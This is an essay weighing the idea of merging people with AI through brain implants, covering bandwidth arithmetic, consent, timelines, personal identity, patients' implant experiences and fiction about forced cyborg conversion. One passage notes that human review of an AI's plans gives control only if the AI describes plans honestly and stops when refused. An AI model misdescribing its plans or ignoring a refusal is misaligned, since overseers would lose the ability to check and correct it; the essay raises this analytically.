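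An interface might improve one weak point, such as the small number of items people can hold in mind at once, without replacing everything else. niplav lists better working memory among the possible benefits, along with more reliable long-term memory and instant access to facts. Going by Bostrom's argument, such improvements are unlikely to add up to superintelligence, but they could still be valuable. Bostrom was asking whether interfaces could produce superintelligence, which niplav notes is a different question from whether they could help people align it.

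When Urban raised a similar worry with Musk in 2017, Musk replied that more bandwidth was "directionally correct". On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that Neuralink "may help with AI safety" but that he wouldn't call it a panacea. He thought Neuralink might raise people's output a thousandfold, or perhaps a millionfold.

Musk puts a person's peak output at 100 bits per second. A millionfold increase would raise that to 100 million, but a computer sending a trillion bits per second would still be 10,000 times as fast. Musk is right that this would be better than the present situation, if the mind could produce that much worth sending. But "directionally correct" is a weak defence when AI is also improving, and at a faster rate.

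### The slow half of the partnership

To estimate how much an interface could help a person keep up, suppose someone has a job that takes two hours. They delegate half of it to an AI that works 100 times as fast and do the rest themselves.

| Who does the job | First hour's work | Second hour's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 60 min | 60 min | 120 min |
| Person and AI | 60 min | 0.6 min | 60.6 min |
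| Person with an interface that doubles their speed, and AI | 30 min | 0.6 min | 30.6 min |
| AI alone | 0.6 min | 0.6 min | 1.2 min |

The interface saves a useful half hour, but the AI alone is still about 25 times as fast as the pair. If the AI then doubles its speed, the pair needs 30.3 minutes and the AI alone 0.6, so the AI is about 50 times as fast, as it was before the person had an implant. This illustrates niplav's third objection. To match the AI in the table, the person would have to work 100 times as fast as before.

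This simplified calculation assumes that the AI can do the person's half equally well, that the two halves can't happen at the same time, and that nobody spends time explaining or checking. The first assumption matters most. If the AI can't do the person's half at all, "AI alone" isn't an option, and doubling the person's speed almost doubles the speed of the whole job.

A reader commenting on *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 post arguing for augmentation, described three periods that each field tends to go through. At first people do better than AI, then people with AI do better than either alone, and finally AI does better without people. Chess has gone through all three. An interface between people and AI is most useful in the middle period, and it might make that period longer.

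People could still matter after that if they only set goals and approve plans. This AI would do a month of human work, about 160 hours, in 96 minutes. A ten-minute human review at the end would add about a tenth to that time, a delay many organisations would accept. An interface that halved the review time would save only five minutes. So the smaller the human role becomes, the less human slowness matters and the weaker the case for an implant.

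The review gives people control only if the AI describes its plan honestly, the reviewer understands it, and the AI stops if the reviewer says no. These are problems of alignment and security, and bandwidth solves none of them. It would also be hard to understand a month's work in ten minutes. If a proper check took two days, competitors would be tempted to skip it, and people would need a law that made everyone wait.

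### A limit set by consent

In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) starts from ethics and reaches a similar limit. Kitamura assumes that people competing with AI still want their decisions to be their own, and that any processing that determines whether consent is valid must happen in the person's own brain.

Let *B* be the capacity of the brain and *F* the flow of information between the brain and the machine. The amount of processing a person can do towards valid consent, *C*, increases with both:

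*C* = *g*(*B*, *F*)

The brain has to handle everything that flows in or out, so *F* can't exceed *B*. Therefore *C* can't exceed *g*(*B*, *B*), however powerful the machine is.

Kitamura then assumes that AI improves exponentially and divides the future into three stages. In the first, the natural brain is good enough. In the second, AI has overtaken it and people need augmentation, which interfaces can provide. In the third, AI passes the limit on consent, and people can keep up only by adding brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, either alone or with an interface. The added tissue counts as part of the brain, so it raises the limit. Kitamura also assumes that larger organoids put the person's identity at greater risk, and therefore prefers combining organoids with an interface, which requires less tissue.

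The middle stage may be short. If an interface can at most double a person's ability, the stage lasts only as long as AI takes to double its own.

Kitamura has measured none of these quantities, and the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. An advocate of the tertiary layer could reject the main assumption by arguing that a machine that is truly part of the person can consent on the person's behalf. But the person's consent would then depend on the machine being trustworthy, which the control argument was meant to establish. The claim that organoids have no upper limit is much weaker, since living tissue needs blood, space and years to grow. Kitamura acknowledges that the model leaves out how quickly the technologies would develop.

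### Whether implants would arrive in time

If superintelligence arrives before useful augmentation, merging can't keep it under control at the start. *We have to Upgrade* estimated that people had about six years of control left, until around 2029, and that augmentation was about 15 years away, around 2038. Some readers thought even this was too optimistic about augmentation. One gave the 15-year estimate essentially no chance because there were no prototypes and no plausible models that could lead to them.

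Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive vary widely. Fortune reported in 2022 that many computer scientists thought it was at least a few decades away and disagreed about whether it would ever come. Musk's July 2026 estimate implies that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence by about 2031.

If Musk is right, superintelligence will arrive at about the time Neuralink might first sell an implant to paralysed Americans. If it takes a few decades, some healthy people might have implants by then. But Musk told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Neuralink should consider augmenting healthy people only after thousands of patients have used the device for years with minimal risk. Just over 30 people have a Neuralink implant now. The much denser devices that might expand someone's thinking are probably further away.

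AI could speed up the development of brain implants by designing better electrodes and decoders, but it can't do much about a trial that has to follow patients for two years. And an AI that could do decades of neuroscience in a few months would already be the kind of AI that merging was meant to keep under control. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* described the risk that the hardware would arrive after human-level AI as a major problem for every safety plan based on neurotechnology.

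Musk's dates for augmentation are no more encouraging. In a July update from Neuralink (2024), he said that reducing the risk from AI through closer symbiosis would take "many years". The next month he said a future of cyborgs was 10 to 15 years away, between 2034 and 2039, which is later than his date for superhuman AI. In June 2025 he said that digital superintelligence would come before implants that dramatically augment people, according to LifeSiteNews' *Elon Musk says Neuralink brain implants will ‘augment human capabilities dramatically’* (2025). In 2017 he had said that superintelligence should not get too far ahead of merging.

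A long delay in AI would change this comparison. One reader of *We have to Upgrade* had left a neuroscience doctorate because AI seemed to be coming too soon. This reader thought that people would need about 20 more years, and that the same effort would do more to delay the loss of control than to speed up augmentation. But advocates of merging assume that nobody can stop AI. If governments could hold it back for 20 years, merging would be one option among several, and they could use the time to work on alignment directly.

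### Enhancing a few researchers

Some advocates of augmentation have the narrower aim of using interfaces to make a few people far more capable than anyone alive, so that those people can solve alignment. This avoids several of the objections to merging. They would only have to solve alignment before AI became uncontrollable, rather than keep up with it forever, and they wouldn't have to connect their brains to an AI they didn't trust. A small number of people might be enough, because a few exceptional researchers often produce a large share of the important results. Someone with extraordinary political skill might instead negotiate a pause in AI development.

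niplav doubts that the benefits would go mainly to safety. Researchers who make AI more powerful would want the same implants, and if both groups became equally faster, nothing would be gained. A company could supply only alignment researchers, but it would need a strong lead over its competitors and the will to turn away rich customers. Greater intelligence might not bring better judgement either. Many of the people now building dangerous systems are already very intelligent, and niplav worries that enhanced people could become "drunk with power".

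Shulman, commenting under *We have to Upgrade* in March 2023, agreed that enhancement could help if it happened on a large scale before human-level AI, but he didn't expect much from it in time. Much of the variation in people's mental abilities comes from early brain development, which makes it difficult to improve an adult's abilities greatly with an implant. Genetic changes would take decades to have an effect. Even successful enhancement would let people keep up with AI for no more than a few weeks or months, because AI would keep improving while their brains stayed much the same. The value of enhancement would therefore have to come from better early decisions, above all from aligning the first human-level systems.

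He thought it more promising to attempt brain emulation with the help of early human-level AI. He also suggested using interfaces to verify treaties, which would require neither enhancement nor merging. If the leaders of the United States and China signed a treaty on AI, a device that could read their intentions might let each check that the other was telling the truth. Today's implants, which decode attempted movements and speech, can't do that.

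## Whether the merged person would still be the same person

Wait But Why quotes Musk as saying of an AI in the tertiary layer, "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you." He could mean that the AI would feel like part of the person, that it really would be part of the person's mind, or that whoever existed before the merger would still exist afterwards. One of these can be true without the others. For example, amputees often feel a hand that no longer exists, and a perfect copy of someone would feel that it was that person and have the same memories, even if the original still existed.

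### What feels like oneself

In a case published in 1999, doctors treating a woman for Parkinson's disease passed a current through an electrode in her brain, and she began to cry. She said that everything was useless and that she no longer wanted to live. She took the despair to be her own, and when the doctors asked why she was sad, she answered in part, "I'm crying over myself, of course." Less than 90 seconds after they stopped the current, the depression vanished, and soon she was joking and pulling the examiner's tie. Frederic Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of Tasmania, quotes the case in a conference talk (Gilbert (2025), *The Psychological Impacts of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces on Human Agency and Autonomy*).

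Musk may therefore be right that something a device writes to the brain could feel like part of oneself, but that feeling would be weak evidence of where a thought or wish came from.

Gilbert has also interviewed people who lived with implants for years. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports on six of the 15 Australians who tried an implant that predicted epileptic seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, software learned each patient's patterns, and a hand-held unit warned them when a seizure was likely. Four of the six said the device gave them more confidence or control, though one of these four didn't think it had changed him as a person. Another patient mostly ignored it.

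Two of the six patients had much stronger reactions than the rest. Patient 6, one of the four who gained confidence or control, said the device was "like an alien at first" but that in time "it became me". Patient 3 said the device made her feel sick all the time and different from everyone else, and she became depressed.

Patient 6's experience counts against Musk's belief that an AI will stay separate from its owner unless the connection is fast. Her implant only read from her brain, and its warnings reached her through her eyes and ears. Even a light with four possible colours conveys at most two bits each time it changes. Patient 3 had the same hardware and hated it. The two women may have reacted differently because Patient 6 had always regarded epilepsy as an enemy, while Patient 3 had pretended it didn't exist, and the device kept reminding her that it did.

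In *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (Kenneally, 2021), Hannah Galvin, who took part in the same trial, gives an account similar to Patient 3's. She felt as if someone else were inside her head. The warning light flashed constantly because she was having as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day without knowing it.

Gilbert and his co-authors acknowledge that six interviews can't show how common either reaction is. But the interviews show that people can come to feel at one with a very simple device, and that an accurate device can still feel like an intruder.

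Gilbert's talk also describes a paralysed man whose implant sends signals from his brain to the muscles of his arm. As the movements came to feel natural, he said, they became "more a part of me". But sometimes the software misread his brain and the arm moved without a command, and he would ask himself, "Did I think that?" He could see the arm move, whereas someone whose AI supplied a thought by mistake might have nothing to check it against.

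### Otto's notebook and an AI in the cloud

Whether a device is part of someone's mind may not depend on how it feels to them. In *The extended mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argue that a mind can include things outside the body. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he needs to know in a notebook, so he looks up the address there and sets off too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers conclude that he also believed it before he looked it up.

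They don't count every tool as part of its user's mind. Otto's notebook meets four conditions:

1. He always has it with him, and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get the information easily.
3. He trusts what he finds automatically.
4. The information is there because he consciously accepted it in the past.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the fourth was necessary, because people may pick up some beliefs without ever noticing.

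The main objection, pressed by the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that depending on something doesn't make it part of you. A diver needs an air tank for every breath, but the tank is not part of the diver's lungs. Clark and Chalmers can answer that their argument rests on what the notebook does, not on Otto's dependence on it. But the notebook doesn't do quite what memory does. If Inga learns that the museum has moved, many of her other beliefs and plans adjust without effort, whereas Otto has to find and correct each affected entry. An implant that updated itself and needed no reading would be much closer to memory than a notebook.

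The philosopher Brie Gertler rejects an earlier step in the argument, the claim that stored beliefs are part of the mind. She limits the mind to what is going on in it, such as conscious thoughts, which excludes even Inga's stored beliefs. On her view, a store of facts would not be part of the mind even inside the skull.

*The Notebook*, a short story in Philosophy Now, updates the example of Otto. His nephew buys him a laptop and installs a program for searching his notes. The notes are still Otto's, but somebody else now decides how he finds them. An AI that a company hosts and updates would give that company much more control.

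An implant could make the AI easier to access than the notebook, so the AI would meet the second condition better. Constant availability is less certain, because it would depend on the connection, the servers and the company's willingness to keep running them. Automatic trust conflicts with Urban's description of the tertiary layer, in which people and their AIs argue about plans at work. If the owner accepted whatever the AI supplied without arguing, the AI would meet the third condition, but the owner would no longer be checking what it supplied.

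The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. An AI's record of what its owner told it could meet this condition, but the conclusions it reaches by itself and whatever it learned in training could not. If the company replaced the model overnight, the owner might wake up "believing" things they had never considered.

Dropping the fourth condition would make it easier to count the AI as part of the user's mind, but each update to the AI would then alter every user's mind. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* asks whether manufacturers should still own a device, and the AI that runs it, once the device has become part of someone's body. This question doesn't arise for Otto's notebook, because he owns it and nobody else writes in it.

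### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

Someone who adds an AI to an intact brain has an obvious claim to be the same person as before, just as someone who learns a language does. The claim is less obvious if the machine takes over the brain's work. In *Could You Merge With AI?* (2020), Turner and Schneider imagine a product called Merge, which transfers all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If surgeons did this neuron by neuron, they would have to replace about 545 every second to finish all 86 billion in that time.

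The usual argument that the customer would survive is:

1. Replacing one neuron with an artificial part that does the same job does not end anyone's existence.
2. If a person survives each replacement, they survive all of them.

Therefore, a person could survive the replacement of the whole brain.

Premise 1 is plausible, since people lose neurons all the time. Premise 2 is weaker. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Small changes can add up to a fatal one even if nobody can say which was decisive.

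The artificial parts might also fail to support consciousness. Schneider has proposed testing this in patients who need a prosthetic chip in a brain area that consciousness depends on. If the chip couldn't support consciousness, they should report that some experience was missing. But a chip that did exactly what the old neurons did would make the patient say the same things whether or not the experience had faded, so the test couldn't prove that such a chip supported consciousness.

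Philosophers also disagree about what keeps someone the same person over time. According to psychological continuity theories, it is the continuation of memories, beliefs, intentions and character. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit defined this continuity in terms of direct connections, such as remembering an experience or acting on an earlier intention. Connectedness is strong if there are at least half as many direct connections as nearly everybody has from one day to the next. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. A seventy-year-old may remember nothing about being five, but is continuous with the child because each day was strongly connected to the next.

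On this theory, the pace of mental change matters more than what the brain is made of. Gradually replacing neurons with working artificial ones would leave the chain unbroken. A sudden upgrade could break it by changing too much of someone's memory and character in one night, even if every biological neuron stayed in place.

According to bodily continuity theories, a person lasts only as long as their living body or, in some versions, their brain. Turner and Schneider conclude that, on the brain version, Merge would kill the customer at some point, though it is hard to say when. Defenders of the theory also have to explain why a body can survive the constant replacement of its molecules but not of its neurons.

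Parfit himself thought identity was the wrong thing to care about. Suppose that either half of your brain could sustain your memories and character, and surgeons transplanted the halves into two different bodies. If only one operation succeeded, you would seem to have survived. If both succeeded, you couldn't be identical to both of the resulting people, because there would be two of them. Yet your relation to each would be just as good as if the other operation had failed, so it makes little sense to call the outcome death. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever causes them. On this view, a customer considering Merge should ask to what degree their mind would carry on.

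| Case | Psychological continuity | Bodily continuity | Parfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI added to an intact brain | Survives, unless the mind changes too abruptly | Survives | Most of what matters continues |
| Neurons replaced over five years | Survives if the parts work | Dies at some point, on the brain version | What matters continues if the parts work |
| Copy made while the original lives | No clear answer, since both qualify | Only the original is the same person | What matters continues in both |

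### "Learning to Be Me"

In Greg Egan's short story "Learning to Be Me" (1990), a small computer gradually comes to match a person's brain, then replaces it all at once. Everyone has this computer, called the jewel, in their head from infancy. It receives the same signals from the senses as the brain does. A second device, the teacher, compares the jewel's responses with the brain's and corrects the jewel until the two match. When people "switch" in adulthood, surgeons give control of the body to the jewel, which will not age, and remove the brain.

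The narrator puts off switching for years because he can't convince himself that the jewel would be him. He finally agrees to the operation, but before it takes place he loses control of his body, which carries on talking and acting without him. He realises that the teacher has failed and that he is the jewel, but he has no way to tell anyone. The surgeons destroy the brain, and he takes over the dead man's life.

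Egan tells the story in the first person. Until the teacher fails, the brain and the jewel have the same thoughts, so when the narrator says that he fears the jewel, the jewel is thinking it too. The "I" that the reader has trusted could be either of them. Feeling entirely like the narrator does not settle whether the jewel is the same person.

Schneider used the story in a *Financial Times* article. According to *Philosophy professor argues that an implanted tool like Neuralink's will be "Suicide for the mind"*, she asked readers to suppose the jewel works perfectly and then to say "which is you — your brain or your jewel?" She doubted that the answer could ever be the jewel.

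The story makes her case stronger than Merge does, because the brain and the jewel run side by side for decades and nothing passes from one to the other at the switch. A defender of psychological continuity could say that the jewel becomes the person once the brain is gone. But then your survival would depend on surgeons destroying your brain, which is a strange condition for survival. Parfit could say that very little is lost so long as the two match. But after the teacher fails, even he would have to accept that something is lost, since the man's last thoughts and experiences end with his brain.

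An AI that learned to imitate its owner from brain recordings would be like the jewel, a copy ready to take over. To avoid this, engineers would have to make each new part replace an old one and work as part of the same brain.

### Schneider's charge of suicide

Schneider's book *Artificial You* (2019) opens in 2045 at a shop called the Center for Mind Design. According to the Library of Congress's Kluge Center (2025), its products include "Human Calculator", for mathematical genius, and "Hive Mind", for experiencing the inner thoughts of loved ones. Her warning to customers, which she repeats with Cody Turner, goes roughly like this:

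1. Everyone has essential properties, without which they would cease to exist.
2. Merging with AI may remove one of them, for example by replacing the biological brain.
3. Knowingly giving up an essential property is tantamount to suicide.

Therefore, merging may amount to suicide, even if the technology works perfectly.

The critical step is premise 2, and Schneider doesn't claim to know which properties are essential. She recommends "metaphysical humility", meaning that people shouldn't risk their lives on a disputed theory. But she told Nautilus, about uploading, that "You wouldn't be conscious, and it wouldn't be you", which she can't know if nobody knows which theory is right.

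Supporters of uploading often argue that the mind is software, so the hardware doesn't matter. Turner and Schneider answer that a program is abstract, like an equation, and exists at no particular time or place, while minds cause things to happen and experience time passing. Supporters could instead say that a mind is a running program, which is a concrete event. But two computers running the same program are two events, so copying the program would start a new mind and leave the old one where it was. This argument works better for gradual replacement, in which the process never stops, than for uploading.

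Other replies question whether survival matters so much. Parfit would say that it doesn't, provided enough of the person's psychology continues, and someone who thinks the self is an illusion would say there is no self to lose. A reader commenting on *Merging with AI would be suicide for the human mind* wrote that being dead while an AI simulated their memories and personality seemed the second-best outcome. That is reasonable for someone who is about to die anyway, but a healthy thirty-year-old would be risking fifty years of life by merging.

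The objection that merging would end the person is weakest against the tertiary layer, which would leave the brain in place. Turner and Schneider themselves advise using AI to supplement intact brain tissue, not replace it, though they warn that a radical enough addition could still end the person. They also want regulators to require that buyers learn about the dispute over identity, much as patients see a counsellor before genetic testing.

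Narrative theories hold that people are partly made by the stories they construct about their own lives, so keeping the brain intact may not be enough to preserve the person. Turner and Schneider point out that cameras and social media already arrange people's memories into stories for them, so that autobiography becomes biography. A tertiary layer could do this constantly, and well enough that its owner stopped trying to construct the story themselves.

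### Patients who say they became someone else

Patient 6 has told her story publicly under her own name, Rita Leggett. When she received the implant in 2010, she was 49 and having a seizure about once a week. Its warnings gave her time to take medication, and the seizures stopped. "We became one," she told Kenneally. But in 2013 NeuroVista, the manufacturer, ran out of money. She and her husband tried to buy the device but were refused, partly because nobody would have been able to maintain it, according to *The Trauma of Losing Your Own Identity Again* (Tubig and Gilbert, 2023). Surgeons removed it, and six years later she wept when Kenneally asked about it.

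Gilbert believes that a new person emerged when Leggett and the device began to work together. Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* quotes a paper on her case that describes a "de novo (symbiotic) person" whom the company did not preserve. If this means that someone died when the device was removed, it is hard to accept. Leggett remembered her life before and with the implant, stayed married to the man she had met while she had it, and mourned its loss herself. Under both psychological and bodily continuity theories, she would be one person throughout. She lost confidence, abilities and a way of seeing herself, which is a grave harm but not a death. She has since learned to recognise the signs of an approaching seizure and takes medication in time to prevent it. She told Kenneally that she would love another implant.

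Far more people have had deep brain stimulation, and some of them also report feeling like someone else. Kenneally describes a French study from 2006 in which 65 per cent of patients saw their marriage or relationship break down within two years of an otherwise successful operation, and 64 per cent wanted to leave their careers. One felt like an electronic doll, and another compared himself to the film cyborg RoboCop, under remote control. But the study had only 29 patients, and the stimulation may not have caused these problems. Gilbert suspected that some couples had built their relationship around the illness and could not adjust to life without it.

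*A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), a more recent study, is much more reassuring. Before surgery, Merner, Frazier and colleagues asked people with Parkinson's disease to name the three characteristics they most feared losing. The patients and their carers, who were relatives or friends, rated those traits before the operation and six and twelve months after it. Among the 49 patients who completed the study, the average ratings rose. Four patients had a meaningful loss in at least one trait, and 23 had only gains. The carers' ratings were similar.

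This is better evidence than interviews that ask people to remember what they used to be like. But it can miss some changes, because someone who feared losing their sense of humour would not have been rating a new tendency to gamble. In an interview study, *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few participants reported new impulsiveness, irritability or selfishness. Some of these changes passed within months and others lasted.

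Researchers still disagree about how often deep brain stimulation changes personality, and few studies have measured it. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reviewed 77 publications and found that 65 were opinion pieces or reviews, ten were interview studies, and only two reported quantitative data. Gilbert has argued that the evidence for personality change is thin. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) replies that the trials he calls for might not be able to show whether stimulation directly causes such changes.

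Part of the difficulty is deciding which changes count as changes in the person. De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming more oneself?*, interviewed 18 people receiving deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They point out that feeling less anxious is different from feeling like a different person, and that a patient may dislike a change and still think it shows who they really are. Some change in the person may also be the purpose of psychiatric treatment. In another study, based on interviews with six people with severe depression and five carers, the patients who benefited felt reconnected with who they had been before the illness (*Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*).

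These patients could compare themselves with an earlier, healthier self. A healthy person who added an AI to their brain would be moving away from the only self they had known, so feeling "more like myself" would be much harder to interpret.

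## Fiction in which people are converted by force

A patient who says an implant made her more herself may be right, but the implant may also have changed her judgment. Writers of stories about forced conversion build plots on this problem. Their converted characters usually say they are better off, but the procedure has often removed whatever would have made them object.

Forced conversion means turning people into cyborgs or members of a group mind without their consent. *We* and *A Deepness in the Sky* fit this definition only loosely, because their victims end up with neither implants nor linked minds. This section includes both novels because in each, someone alters people's brains to make them more obedient or more useful.

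### Imagination as a disease

The Russian novelist Yevgeny Zamyatin wrote *We* in 1920. It takes place centuries from now in the United State (the One State in later translations), where people have numbers for names, live in glass buildings and follow the same timetable. The narrator, D-503, is building a spaceship and keeps a diary in praise of the state. Then he falls in love with I-330, a revolutionary, and starts to have feelings he takes for an illness.

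The state agrees with him. In the 1924 English translation, the official newspaper announces that scientists have found the centre of "fancy", or imagination, in "a miserable little nervous knot" in the frontal lobe, and that three doses of X-rays will cure it for ever. The newspaper holds up machines as the standard because cranes don't sigh at night and pumps don't smile dreamily at their work. It tells citizens that they are already as precise as pendulums, thanks to "the system of Taylor". Frederick Winslow Taylor was an American engineer who timed factory workers' movements to make them more efficient.

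The state introduces compulsion by degrees. On the first day people queue for the Great Operation, and D-503 is overjoyed, though he wants to see I-330 before he has it. She points out that it would cure him of her. Then about fifty people who have had the operation march out like tractors under a banner inviting everyone to follow, link arms and sweep the crowd towards the doors. Later the state announces in the newspaper that everyone has a day to attend or face execution. A woman who works with children says that they had to be tied up with ropes, and that one must love "pitilessly".

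In the end officials tie D-503 to a table too. The novel consists entirely of his diary, so the operation shows in his style. The metaphors and broken-off sentences disappear, and he writes that "a splinter has been taken out of my head" and that he can't stop smiling. He has betrayed the revolutionaries, and he calmly watches I-330 suffocating under a glass bell. When she throws back her head and half closes her eyes, he remarks, "This reminded me of something." Two entries earlier he had described her doing the same in bed. He retains some trace of the memory, but it no longer means anything to him.

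Nobody in the novel reverses the operation, but the state's victory is incomplete. Fighting continues in the west of the city, and O-90, who is pregnant with D-503's child and dreaded the cure, has escaped beyond the wall.

Critics have disagreed about Zamyatin's target since at least 1946. George Orwell, in *Freedom and Happiness (Review of ‘We’ by Yevgeny Zamyatin)*, argued that Zamyatin was aiming at industrial civilisation in general, because nobody in Russia in the early 1920s would have rebelled against life for being too safe and comfortable. The literary historian Gleb Struve replied that Zamyatin certainly had the Soviet Union in mind, since it was already a one-party dictatorship and refused to publish the book, but he agreed that the novel was also a protest against the machine age. Zamyatin was an engineer and had gone to England during the First World War to work on icebreakers.

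The mention of Taylor suggests that Zamyatin could aim at both targets at once. Lenin had recommended trying Taylor's methods in Soviet industry in 1918, so the factory discipline that Orwell saw in the book was also Bolshevik policy. The Cold War reading came later. Open Forum's *Happiness without freedom, or freedom without happiness* points out that *We* helped shape how the West imagined the Soviet Union, but that Zamyatin wrote it two years before that state formally existed.

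### The Caps

Unlike the adults in *We*, nobody in John Christopher's Tripods novels for children (1967–68) remembers life before the operation. Aliens conquered the Earth generations ago, and people now live in villages with little machinery. When children turn fourteen, one of the aliens' huge three-legged machines lifts them inside and returns them with a metal mesh, the Cap, joined to the skull. Their families celebrate with a feast.

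The Cap makes its wearer revere the Tripods and stop asking questions about them. It leaves affection, humour and practical skills mostly alone. Jack, the older cousin of the narrator, Will Parker, wonders aloud about the Tripods shortly before his Capping. Afterwards he is cheerful, hard-working and no longer curious. In return, he counts as a man and lives in a world without war. The Cap fails in some people and drives them mad. These "Vagrants" wander the roads, and everyone else pities and feeds them.

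The Cap is dangerous in Christopher's books because the Capped are likeable. On his way to join the free people in the mountains, Will stays at a French castle and grows close to the family's daughter, Eloise. He assumes she is too young for a Cap until he pulls off her turban and sees one. He is still tempted to stay. Then Eloise becomes queen of the family's tournament and happily tells him that she will go to serve the Tripods in their city. In the second book, Will finds her body there, preserved in a display of beautiful things.

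The control ends when rebels destroy the aliens' cities, and the people who had worn Caps for decades can think freely again. Christopher treats this as a mixed success, because the Caps had also kept the peace. The nations soon start quarrelling, and the trilogy closes with the collapse of a conference that was supposed to unite them.

The novels can be read as a story about growing up as much as about invasion. Jack's parents want him to be Capped, and no soldier forces him to go. They want it because they were Capped themselves and can no longer question whether they should.

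### From spare parts to recruits

The Cybermen of *Doctor Who* grew out of a medical worry. Their inventor, Kit Pedler, ran an anatomy department at the Institute of Ophthalmology in London. In Radio Times' *The day a Cyberman went shopping in St. Pancras* (1968), he recalled talking with his wife, also a doctor, about replacement surgery. They imagined someone with so many mechanical parts "that he didn't know whether he was a human or a machine".

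Salusbury writes in *Father of the Cybermen* that surgeons at the time relied on enormous heart-lung machines, and that some experts seriously proposed wiring amputees' nerves to equipment so that brain signals could control it directly. Pedler first pictured his creatures as "space monks", but the script editor, Gerry Davis, urged him to draw on his fears about surgery.

The Cybermen first appeared in *The Tenth Planet*, which aired in October 1966, according to DoctorWho.tv's page on the story. They arrive at an Antarctic base from Mondas, Earth's lost twin planet. In the transcript at TARDIS Guide, a Cyberman named Krail explains that their lives were getting shorter, so their doctors devised spare parts until they could replace almost the whole body. The doctors also removed "weaknesses" from the brain, by which he means emotions. The actors wore cloth over their faces and left their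 hands bare, so viewers could still see the person underneath.

Krail offers the humans "freedom from disease, protection against heat and cold, true mastery". When Polly, the Doctor's companion, asks whether Cybermen would care about someone in pain, he answers that there would be no need, because Cybermen don't feel any. Having lost the experience of pain, he can't understand why her question matters. But he also makes an awkward point, that people are dying all over her world and she does not care about them. She can only reply that the deaths in front of her are avoidable.

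The Cybermen's offer of conversion is hardly a free choice, because Mondas is draining the Earth's energy and anyone who declines will die. The Cybermen came for the energy they need to survive, not to convert people. Six years earlier, Clynes and Kline had proposed adapting astronauts' bodies to space so that astronauts would be free to think and feel, but the people of Mondas gave up feeling when they altered their own bodies to survive.

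By *The Tomb of the Cybermen* (1967), the Cybermen want the humans themselves. They kept themselves alive with spare parts in the first story, and now they treat other people as the parts. They have run short of replacements and are dying out, so they have frozen themselves in a tomb that only clever people could open. According to a second transcript at TARDIS Guide, their Controller tells the archaeologists who wake them, "You belong to us. You shall be like us." Klieg, a logician who had hoped for an alliance, learns that he will lead a new race once they have eliminated fear from his brain.

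The Cybermen only partly convert Toberman, a servant on the expedition, replacing his arm and taking control of his mind. Enough of him remains that when the Doctor reminds him he is a man, he turns on the Controller. He dies closing the tomb.

Salusbury thinks the Cybermen are frightening partly because people might want to join them. Later writers developed this idea further. In the 2006 television story, the Cybermen come from a company run by John Lumic, a dying man whom the scriptwriter, Tom MacRae, described as "desperate to save himself". Londoners have already bought his earpieces, which deliver the daily news, and he uses them to march people to the conversion factory. A device in each Cyberman suppresses emotion. When the Doctor switches these devices off, the Cybermen realise what has happened to them, and the shock destroys them.

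"World Enough and Time" (2017) returns to Pedler's hospital. Half-converted patients press a key that makes a machine say "pain" over and over, and a nurse walks round turning down the volume. The scene casts doubt on Krail's claim that Cybermen feel no pain.

### What critics have seen in the Cybermen

The medical reading has the best support, since it comes from Pedler himself. According to *Doctor Who villains echo concerns about technology* (2013), Chris Willmott and Bonnie Green take a similar view in an essay on the Cybermen.

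Pedler also disliked conformity. He told Radio Times that city people lived in "multi-storied beehives" where systems analysts ordered their entire lives. This fits Geraghty's argument in *From Balaclavas to Jumpsuits* (2008) that the Cybermen expressed British fears of lost identity, totalitarianism and American economic power. His best example is *The Invasion* (1968), in which the Cybermen's human ally is an electronics magnate who says his whole empire depends on "uniformity, duplication". Pedler had less to do with that serial, though, and Salusbury says its scriptwriter made only casual use of Pedler's ideas.

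The evidence for a Cold War reading is thinner. Geraghty cites Alan Barnes, who suggests that *The Tenth Planet* may set soulless communists against trigger-happy Americans. The base's American commander fits this reading, because he is eager to fire a doomsday bomb at Mondas. But the Cybermen have no party, ideology or leader to worship, and Pedler's account of their origins does not mention the Soviet Union.

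### The Borg

The Borg of *Star Trek* combine the Cybermen's surgery with a group mind. Maurice Hurley, who created them, first imagined a race of insects, but that would have cost too much to film. They appear in "Q Who" (1989) as cyborgs who want the starship *Enterprise* for its technology and mostly ignore its crew. Visitors to their ship find a baby that already has implants.

The Borg began converting others in their second story, as the Cybermen had. In "The Best of Both Worlds" (1990), they abduct the ship's captain, Jean-Luc Picard, and fit him with machinery. He loses his name, becoming Locutus, and says "we" instead of "I". The Borg leave his memory and expertise intact and use both to destroy a fleet sent to stop them. During the surgery, a tear runs down his cheek, the only sign that he knows what is happening. Locutus describes assimilation, the Borg's word for conversion, as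 a way to improve life for every species.

Picard's crew capture him, use his link to disable the Borg ship, and remove the implants. In the following episode, "Family", he still has to live with what the Borg did with his knowledge. At his brother's vineyard in France, he breaks down in the mud and weeps because he was not strong enough to stop them from using him.

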